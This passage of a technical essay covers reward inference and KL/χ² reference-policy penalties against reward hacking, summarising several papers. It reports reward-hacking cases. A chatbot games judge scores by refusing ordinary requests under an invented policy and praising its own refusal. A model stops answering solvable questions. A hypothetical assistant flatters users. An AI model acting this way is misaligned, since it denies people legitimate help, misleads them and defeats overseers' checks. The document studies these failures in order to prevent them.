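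| Mornings on autopilot (h) | Old road when she actually chooses | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | Old road by 0.85 |
| 20% | 62.5% | Old road by 0.51 |
| 40% | 50% | None |
| 60% | 25% | New road by 1.10 |

Every row predicts the old road on 70% of mornings, so watching her for another year would not show which row is right.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward. It describes a person as a reward plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. This holds even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions,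 whatever an assistant does, there is some possible reward under which its shortfall from the best achievable result is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue as follows:

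1. Applying a planner to its reward produces the person's behaviour. That takes one short instruction, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few short instructions can turn the behaviour into an absurd pair that fits it. One such pair combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
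3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

The pair that rewards whatever the person does is the extreme case of the commuter's problem, because it treats every habit and slip as a goal. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Someone who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible, and reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program's length.

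Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. A realistic planner has to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next. These are good reasons to expect complexity, but simplicity would be an inadequate guide even if the true reward and its opposite were equally simple.

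People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

Looking inside a decision-maker can help an observer infer its goal. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but a program that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good looks different from one that estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. An observer can use this difference only if the program's variables represent what their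 names suggest.

### How wrong the behaviour model may be

Any practical method has to assume a model of behaviour, and that model will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which errors each standard model can tolerate by checking whether the inferred reward has the same best policy as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Guarantees the right best policy if | Guarantees the right full ranking if |
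|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | The model is exactly right | Never |
| Boltzmann | The person takes the best action most often, and every other action sometimes | Only ρ is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The Boltzmann model can identify the best policy even when a person often chooses another one. If the commuter had taken the new road on 51% of mornings, the algorithm would have ranked it first, whatever her reasons on the other 49%, but it cannot do so at 30%. The rest of the ranking can still be wrong when there are more than two options. Suppose a person takes the best of three options 50% of the time, the worst 30% and the middle one 20%. The algorithm ranks the best option first but ranks the worst above the middle one, which matters if the best option later becomes unavailable.

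All these guarantees also require the algorithm to know how actions change the world and how strongly the person discounts future rewards. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the error that wrong assumptions cause in the inferred reward, on a scale from 0 (two rewards rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

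For example, a person can go straight to a destination or stop on the way, and each step's delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.95. Any reward can be changed by adding 950 for reaching the stop and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a factor of 0.95, the later loss is worth 950, so the two changes cancel and her behaviour stays the same. At 0.94, the loss is worth 940, so the changes make stopping worth 10 more, or 10 less if their signs are reversed. An algorithm that assumes 0.94 therefore cannot determine from her behaviour which of these rewards she has, although at 0.94 they can make opposite actions optimal.

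The example also suggests that the everyday risk is smaller than the theorem implies. Few people would assign a value of 950 to a stop and −1,000 to leaving it, and the numbers have to be more extreme the closer the two discount rates are. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case. Excluding implausible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the person's true reward is not excluded.

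Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a tiny bias that ruins the inference, but only by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions. If action probabilities respond smoothly enough to the reward, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed model)

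where c is larger when the evidence distinguishes more sharply between rewards. A better behaviour model then guarantees a smaller maximum error. In their experiments with simulated biases in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, and with demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

This is reassuring about small errors in the model, but ignoring a strong habit is a large error. Suppose the commuter values the new road by 1 more than the old, and the algorithm considers gaps between −1 and 1. With ρ at 1, the Boltzmann model expects her to take the old road on 27% of mornings, but she takes it on 70%, a divergence of 0.40 nats. The formula then allows the inferred gap to be off by about 2.0, and it is actually off by 1.85.

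Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because gaps of +0.01 and −0.01 are numerically close but lead to opposite choices of road. The proof also assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false.

### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can work without a record of anyone's actions. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in a busy room, its owner has probably been walking around it. A robot can infer that it should do the same, even if nobody mentioned the vase.

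Their algorithm considers every sequence of past actions that could have led to the present state. For each possible reward, it adds up the probabilities of those sequences for a person pursuing that reward, then selects the reward that makes the present state most probable. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of this reward and the one its designer specified.

The researchers compared this with two simpler safeguards. The first penalises any change to the features of the present state, which makes that state a reference point. The second penalises actions that make other states unreachable. The table shows which robots behaved as intended in small grid worlds.

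| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on change | Penalty on lost options | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continue an apple harvest | No | No | No | Yes |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running, unasked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from the owner's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

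The robot penalised for change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. Inference did better because it can separate changes that people want from changes they don't. It failed with the distant vase because the owner would never have come near it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it. When the algorithm did not know where she had started, it considered more routes, including some that would have broken the vase, and the robot then avoided the vase.

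The method depends on people having made an effort to get what they want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), an accompanying article, gives the example of a vase that gathers dust. This happens under almost any reward, so the dust is little evidence of whether the owner wants the vase clean, and the algorithm infers no such wish. A messy room likewise gives the robot no reason to tidy, so it treats the owner's neglect as indifference even if she would like the room clean.

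Neglect can also look like a positive preference. Suppose a tap has dripped for 100 days, and the algorithm treats each day as a separate Boltzmann choice, with ρ = 1, between repairing it and leaving it. If the owner preferred leaving it by 3 units, the chance of 100 days without a repair would be 0.8%, compared with 51% at 5 units. The algorithm therefore infers a strong preference for leaving the tap alone. If it attributes 1 of the 5 units to the effort of a repair, it will attribute the other 4 to a liking for the drip, even though the owner may never have noticed it.

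Shah and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in the apple test. When the algorithm assumed that the owner had been at work for 100 steps, two apples in the basket implied that she cared little about apples, since she could have picked many more. Overestimating the time did less harm to inferences about what to avoid, because a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care. The method also misses preferences that nobody had to act on, such as wanting oxygen in the atmosphere, which people did not put there.

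Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to simulated robots in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, reproducing a skill from a single snapshot. The test shows that the method can scale, but not how well it works when the snapshot reflects neglect, because this snapshot came from a policy that was optimal for the skill.

### Adding what is known about people's errors

An algorithm can correct for a bias that researchers understand. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but a month later would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting explains this reversal by dividing a reward by 1 + k · delay. With k at 0.2 per day, the $110 is worth more a month ahead (15.3 against 14.3), but the $100 is worth more on the day (100 against 91.7). *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) includes both this bias and false beliefs in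 its model of behaviour. One simulated agent does not foresee that she will want to stop at a donut store once she is close to it. An algorithm that uses a model with the bias can explain the stop without inferring that she preferred donuts all along.

Bias can make a person's goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of the rewards near it, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Hong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an algorithm can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one if it knows the type of bias.

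Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it, having underestimated the work. An algorithm that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student loves writing late at night, and a system acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

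They therefore tried to learn the bias from data. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the researcher knows the person's goal in some of the tasks. One such task might be the commuter's drive to catch a flight, when she certainly wants the faster road. If she still takes the old road 70% of the time, the researcher has direct evidence of a habit.

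A neural network that learned the simulated person's planning method could infer rewards better than an algorithm with the wrong bias built in. But the network planned only approximately, which lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better overall. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with known biases.

Researchers can state some assumptions explicitly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that behaviour determines the reward exactly if the researcher knows one policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. Knowing that policy fixes the zero point of the reward scale. It would not reveal the commuter's habit, because the proof still assumes a correct model of how she chooses.

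Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other sources of data. Researchers could ask the commuter which road she prefers. Suppose she names the new road in 9 of 10 answers, and the algorithm pools these with 1,000 recorded trips. With ρ at 1 for both sources, the trips outweigh the answers, and the algorithm still favours the old road by 0.82. Treating the trips as noisier, with ρ at 0.1, raises that margin to about 4.5, for the same reason that a lower ρ enlarged the original error. The answers help only if the algorithm models the habit or gives the trips less weight in some other way.

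### Goals inferred from language models

Researchers have also proposed using IRL to find out what a trained model pursues. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes IRL as a way to probe the otherwise opaque reward models behind language models by reconstructing the objectives implicit in human behaviour. Treating habits as goals may be acceptable in an audit. The flattering assistant agrees in 80% of its replies, so the Boltzmann model with ρ = 1 assigns agreement a reward ln 4, or 1.39, higher than correction. That is a fair summary of the assistant's behaviour, whether or not agreement is a goal in any deeper sense. But using the inferred reward to train a successor would be dangerous, because a policy that maximised it would agree every time.

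A reward written as readable code would make such a mistake easier to catch, because a reviewer could spot a line that rewards the assistant for agreeing with the user. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model in an evolutionary search to write reward code that fits expert demonstrations. They tested it on simulated robots, instruction-following in grid worlds and tasks on Android phones, and report that the rewards were accurate and trained strong policies. But the demonstrations came from experts, so these tests don't show how often a reviewer would find a fault learned from a flawed system's logs.

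Other work adjusts the rationality parameter when training language models on people's judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises earlier methods for setting one value for a whole scenario. If a question tends to provoke a bias, those methods give less weight to every judgement about it, including judgements that avoided the bias. The paper proposes setting the parameter for each response instead. The equivalent for the commuter would be to discount the mornings when she acted out of habit and keep those when she actually chose, which requires some way of telling them apart.

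## Weakening, updating or removing the reference policy

A developer who knows that the reference policy is flawed can lower the penalty strength, replace the reference with a newer policy, or train without a penalty. All of these give the reward more influence. The new policy then keeps less of the original reference's bad behavior, but also less of its good behavior, and mistakes in the reward do more damage. How far a developer can safely reduce the original reference's influence depends on how well the reward tracks the true goal, which is hard to measure.

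### A guarantee relative to the reference policy

A traffic planner might reward cars for average speed because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this kind of correlation to define reward hacking. A proxy reward is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

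Their main theorem limits how bad the result can be. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · {gain in proxy reward − √[(1 − r²) · χ²]}

The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action. It is the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The square root is the most a policy at that divergence can gain from the remainder.

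Suppose r is 0.8, and the new policy visits half of the reference policy's cases twice as often and never visits the rest. The ratio is 2 for every case it visits, so χ² is 1. If the proxy reward has risen by 0.8 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.25 standard deviations. If the new policy keeps only a tenth of the cases, χ² is 9, and the proxy reward must rise by more than 1.8 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

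This guarantee is weak when the reference policy is poor. Suppose the flattering assistant earns a true reward of 1 for each correction and 0 for each flattering reply. It averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a guaranteed gain of 0.25 standard deviations is worth 0.1. The successor would correct at least 30% of mistakes but might flatter the other 70% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues can show that the trained policy is near-optimal only when the reference policy was already near-optimal.

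The theorem also requires that the proxy correlate positively with the true reward on the reference policy's own behaviour. If a reward model scores a flattering reply above a correction that has a higher true reward, the correlation across these two replies is −1, and the theorem does not apply.

The theorem suggests penalising √χ² with a weight of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. This weight falls slowly as the proxy improves, from 0.87 standard deviations at r = 0.5 to 0.44 at r = 0.9, and it reaches 0.1 only at r = 0.995. By this worst-case reasoning, a developer needs an almost perfect proxy to justify a very weak penalty.

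### Five environments with and without a penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments with flawed proxies:

- In a traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes.
- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In a diabetes simulation, the proxy favours saving money on insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health.
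- In a toy garden, a robot earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered.
- For a chatbot, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

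| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
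| χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up performing far worse than its reference policy. In the traffic simulation, a controlled car stopped permanently on the on-ramp. This let highway traffic move quickly and raised the average speed, but the cars behind the stopped one waited indefinitely.

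The researchers chose the best weights using the true reward, which a real developer cannot see. The safe range can also be narrow. Weakening the chatbot's KL penalty from 0.8 to 0.025 raised its true reward from 16.25 to 16.81, but weakening it to 0.008 cut the reward to 12.73. In traffic, halving the best weight on the χ² penalty left the median almost unchanged at −1.35, but the results varied so much that some runs must have collapsed. At a quarter of the best weight, the median was −54.35. A developer who gradually weakens the penalty for departing from a flawed reference policy could therefore see real improvement until shortly before a collapse.

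The best weights for the χ² penalty on visits were still much lower than the theorem implies for most proxies. In the traffic, diabetes and garden environments, they were 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation, which the theorem gives only for a correlation of about 0.98. The theorem covers the worst case, and these environments were apparently milder.

None of the five reference policies was deliberately bad. The traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, the diabetes policy imitated a tuned controller, and the pandemic policy imitated a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. For the garden, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random to leave room for improvement. In additional experiments, they changed how they trained the penalty but kept the same reference policies.

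The table gives only indirect evidence about poor reference policies. In traffic and diabetes, the χ² penalty on visits closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the reference policy scored several times worse than a policy trained on the true reward, and even the best penalty, a KL penalty on situations alone, closed only about a fifth of the gap, with a score of −10.24. The weak reference policy may explain this, but so may the proxy, which ignores an important downside.

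### Penalising visits instead of actions

In the diabetes simulation, penalties on actions prevented the collapse but left the patient slightly worse off than the reference policy did. The trained policy gave only a little less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so its actions looked similar. But the small differences accumulated and moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits applies directly to this change, because the trained policy now spends its time in situations that the reference policy seldom reached.

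Small differences between two policies' actions can add up to large differences in the states they reach. Suppose the reference policy leaves a safe state with probability 1% at each step, and the new policy leaves it with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their actions in that state is only 0.004 nats per step. After 100 steps, however, the reference policy has a 37% chance of still being in the safe state, compared with 13% for the new policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that almost none of the possible penalties on the average divergence between actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

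For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the model's reply does not affect which prompt it gets. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations with users. Penalising visits has a drawback if the reference policy is poor, because an agent whose predecessor usually abandoned a task halfway would be penalised for reaching the situations after that point, even if it got there by small and sensible changes.

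The choice between χ² and KL involves a similar trade-off. Raising a fault's frequency from one in a thousand replies to every reply takes 6.9 nats of KL divergence but a √χ² of about 32. Starting from one in a million, it takes 13.8 nats and a √χ² of 1,000. A χ² penalty is therefore much better at keeping rare faults rare, but it penalizes good replies just as heavily if the reference policy almost never gives them.

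### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition of a proxy. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy that does best against the worst of them. If a policy's proxy reward is g standard deviations above the reference policy's, its worst-case gain in true reward is

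r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

In the example with r and g at 0.8 and χ² at 1, the newer formula guarantees a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 from the earlier theorem. For a positive g, both limits equal zero when g² = (1 − r²) · χ². The newer formula therefore guarantees an improvement in exactly the same cases as the older one, and gives a better estimate of its size.

The method is strictest about actions the reference policy never takes. The correlation covers only what the reference policy does, so it does not limit how bad the true reward for any other action could be. A policy that takes such an action has an unlimited worst-case loss, so a policy perfectly trained against the worst case would never take one. Like the pessimistic imitator described earlier, the method excludes untried improvements along with untried mistakes.

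A penalty on visits enforces this rule only if the developer can measure visits accurately. Both research groups train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' records apart, and use its output to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each case. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little. In the traffic task, its loss stayed at about 1.4, no better than guessing. Longer training brought the loss below 0.2, and policies trained with the better discriminator spent much less time in cases that the reference policy never visited.

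In the pandemic and diabetes simulations, the discriminator reported no such cases for any policy. Liu and colleagues think it may have failed to detect them.

Their policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's and remained competitive on the true reward. But the worst-case scores leave out the situations where the loss could be unlimited, because the researchers excluded runs that entered unvisited cases and reported the time spent there separately. They varied r but, like Laidlaw's group, did not compare good and bad reference policies. A version that assumed the reward depends on a known list of features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from the list.

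### Resetting the reference to the latest policy

A developer can also keep the penalty and replace the flawed reference policy with the policy that training has just produced. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what repeated replacement does. The first round gives

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

where r is now the reward again. If π₁ becomes the reference policy for the second round, the result is

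π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

After n rounds the exponent is n · r/β. If each round reaches its optimum, n rounds with the same reward therefore give exactly the same policy as one round with the penalty strength cut to β/n. In log-odds,

final error = error in the original reference + n · (error in the reward gap)/β

The original fault always remains in this expression. Its effect fades only when the correct part of the reward, which also grows n-fold, outweighs it. The table shows three cases with β = 1.

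| Case | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common flattery; reward favours correction by 1 | 80% | 60% | 35% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| Common flattery; reward is indifferent | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Rare flattery; reward favours it by 0.85 | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.55% | 6.6% | 83% |

Resetting the reference works well in the first case and has no effect in the second. In the third, a penalty that kept a rare fault rare for one round lets it become dominant after ten. Each round still looks cautious because the developer measures divergence from a reference that has moved. As with a monitor whose baseline follows recent behaviour, the developer can catch this drift by also recording the distance from the original policy.

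Training a new reward model for each round makes resetting safer. After n rounds, the exponent is the sum of the rewards divided by β, so errors that differ between reward models partly cancel. If these errors are independent and of similar size, their total grows only with the square root of n, while the correct part of the sum grows with n. Errors that all the reward models share still grow n-fold, and the flaws in a reward model trained on the policy's own outputs are often shared.

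The second option is to replace the reference only in part. Suppose each new reference's log-probabilities are a weighted average, with weight a on the latest policy and 1 − a on the original one, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The reward's total effect then settles at 1/(1 − a) times the effect of a single round. If a is 0.9, the total effect never exceeds ten times that of a single round, however long training continues. The developer still has to choose a, which amounts to choosing a penalty strength.

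Real training rarely reaches the optimum in each round, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its speed. Under exact optimisation, resetting the reference policy has no advantage over weakening the penalty, so any practical advantage must come from how training proceeds, for example by taking smaller steps or by letting the developer inspect the policy between rounds.

### Training without a penalty

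Some developers now leave the penalty out of reinforcement learning. Researchers at Meta and Yale did so at two stages of one project, with very different results (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*).

In the first stage, the researchers trained small language models to judge answers. The standard was the scores, from 0 to 9, that a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had given a large set of answers. Some of the judges reasoned in writing before giving a score. The researchers trained these judges first to imitate the larger model's reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores closer to the standard. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the results, so they set its weight to zero. The reinforcement learning mainly improved formatting, reducing malformed outputs, such as endless repetition, from 5–10% of cases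 to less than 1%.

Leaving out the penalty makes sense in that setting because a program can check each score against the recorded one, so the reward measures exactly what the developer asked for. Weakening the penalty then only makes it easier for the reward to outweigh the reference policy's mistakes. But the recorded scores can be wrong, and a judge trained to match them will copy those errors.

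In the second stage, the researchers trained chatbots to earn high scores from the small judges. They again left out the penalty by default because they saw no benefit. Chatbots trained with judges that scored without reasoning mostly reached their own judge's maximum score of 9, but gpt-oss-120b eventually gave them very low scores. Larger judges delayed this reward hacking but did not prevent it.

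The researchers then tested whether a KL penalty would have helped. They tried weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, which has 14 billion parameters, and a chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B. Reward hacking occurred at every weight. They note that an earlier study of reward models also found no measurable improvement from a KL penalty under the standard judge.

This is good evidence against relying on a small KL penalty, but the test covered only one judge and one chatbot, and none of the penalty weights was large. The training algorithm rescales rewards so that a typical difference between replies to the same prompt is about 1. As a rough guide, under the formula for the best policy, a reply whose reward is one unit higher than another's can gain 10 in log-odds over it, even at a weight of 0.1. That is enough to raise a fault from one in a thousand replies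 to about 96% of them. A weight of 1 might have prevented the hacking, but possibly by preventing most of the learning too.

The result also differs from the chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a KL weight of 0.025 kept the true reward above the reference policy's in the median run, although the penalty was unreliable even there. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained chatbots with the reference policy, the chatbot from one of the five runs with a KL penalty won only 12% of comparisons, while those from all five runs with a χ² penalty won between 52% and 54%. The two studies used different models, rewards and training algorithms, so a penalty strength that works in one project may not work in another.

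Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama chatbot with a judge that reasoned before scoring, again without a penalty. The chatbot earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well, by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a policy that banned them and adding a note that praised its own refusal. The reference policy would almost never write such a reply, so a strong enough penalty should discourage it. But Liu and colleagues tested the penalty only with a non-reasoning judge, so it is still unknown whether it would prevent these replies when the judge reasons.

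### When a sound reference loses its pull

A penalty can fail even if the reference policy behaves well. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a scoring rule meant to discourage models from making things up. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and declining to answer earns 0. With λ at 4.5, a model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right.

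Suppose a model answers 88% of questions and gets 60% of those answers right. Each answer scores −1.2 on average, so the model scores about −1.06 per question. If it declined everything, it would score 0 and be only ln(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats, from the reference policy. Declining everything therefore beats the original behaviour whenever β is below about 0.5, and Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range.

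The best policy would still answer the questions that the model usually gets right. But the decision to answer draws on parameters that all questions share, so losses on hard questions also make the model less willing to answer easy ones. The penalty should then pull it back towards answering. If the model answers with probability p and the reference policy with probability p₀, the strength of that pull, apart from β, is

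p(1 − p) · |ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]|

The logarithms grow slowly as p approaches zero, while the factor p(1 − p) shrinks quickly. With p₀ at 88%, the pull at an answer rate of 1 in 10,000 is about 440 times weaker than at 50%. The factor p(1 − p) also weakens the push from the reward, so the model continues to answer almost nothing for a long time. Meanwhile, its average score rises towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

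Within ten training steps, the rule stopped a language model with 1.5 billion parameters from answering questions it could still solve. Che and colleagues show that reversing the divergence, to KL(π₀ ‖ π), would prevent a total collapse, because this divergence grows without limit as the model stops answering. They prefer to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The developer then withholds low-confidence answers only when people use the model. In their experiments, this improved accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

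### Using a sound reference to limit side effects

A good reference policy is useful when narrow training can damage abilities that the developer never meant to change. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault, to test methods for finding it. They examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules, all made by supervised fine-tuning. This method trains a model to imitate target answers, and its basic form has no reference policy. The models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and they scored 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked.

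The researchers retrained all 80 from the same starting model with DPO, which does use a reference policy, and recovered a significant part of both losses. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference policy, because DPO also differs in learning from pairs of good and bad answers instead of single targets.

Wang and colleagues also recommend merging the trained model with the original by averaging their parameters:

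merged parameters = (1 − q) · original + q · trained

At q = 1 the model keeps all of its new behaviour, and at q = 0 it is the original model. Intermediate values preserved general ability and natural reasoning better than training alone. The tests measured lost ability but not emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

Merging requires no reward model, so a developer can choose q after training by testing several values. But merging moves every behaviour back towards the original. If the developer is trying to train flattery out of the assistant, a lower q brings back some of the flattery along with the lost abilities.

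## Written rules as the reference point

The reference points described so far mostly come from past behaviour or past judgements. A developer can instead write a rule and check whether each action satisfies it, regardless of how common the action was in the past. A detector fitted to the flattering assistant's logs classifies flattery as normal, but a checker with the rule "correct users' factual mistakes" should flag all of it.

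A written rule can still be a faulty reference point. Its text may leave something out or contradict itself, and whoever applies the rule may misinterpret it. People cannot read every reply, so developers usually have a language model check replies against the rule, and the model also makes mistakes.

Some AI developers now publish long rulebooks for their models. The Model Spec covers how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and behave safely, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* distinguishes clear rules, which are more transparent in advance, from good judgement that a model applies in context.

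### Turning rules into a score

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, turned OpenAI rules about refusals into a training reward. Their starting reward model was trained only on judgements of helpfulness and did not distinguish a good refusal from a harmful answer.

They first split the rules into yes-or-no statements, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply. The rules also rank combinations of statements. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above a reply with the forbidden content. The total reward is

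reward model score + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

where each φᵢ is a probability from the grader and each wᵢ is its weight. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues compared pairs of replies in which reply a should rank above reply b, and minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + total reward of b − total reward of a)

This loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

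The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions. For comparison, they trained another model on ratings from annotators who knew the same rules. Members of the research team then judged the results without knowing which model had written each reply.

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
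| With annotators' safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, but their lead over helpfulness data alone was small on this test, which had only 70 requests that the model should refuse. The difference was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, where the share of replies without forbidden content rose from 69% to 96%. That measurement came from the grader's own statements, but two other automated tools also found large improvements.

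The annotators' data also shows why a rule can work better than examples of it. The first model trained on those ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the examples with safe requests included a badly rated refusal, which was too few to train the reward model to mark such refusals down. Mu and colleagues had to add more of these examples by hand. A rule-based reward penalises a needless refusal whenever the model produces one in training, even if nobody has collected an example of it.

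### What happens when a rule leaves something out

The rule-based reward is added to the ordinary reward model's score, so that score alone still determines the reward wherever no rule applies. Suppose the flattering assistant agrees with a mistaken user in 60% of replies, evades the mistake with a compliment in 20% and corrects the user in 20%. The reward model scores both kinds of flattery 0.85 above a correction, and the penalty strength β is 1.

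The developer writes a rule against agreeing with false statements and deducts 3 points for breaking it. The table shows the best policy under the KL penalty, assuming the grader makes no mistakes.

| Reply | Reference policy | No rule | Rule against agreeing | Second rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 60% | 68% | 9% | 2% |
| Evades with a compliment | 20% | 23% | 63% | 10% |
| Corrects the mistake | 20% | 10% | 27% | 88% |

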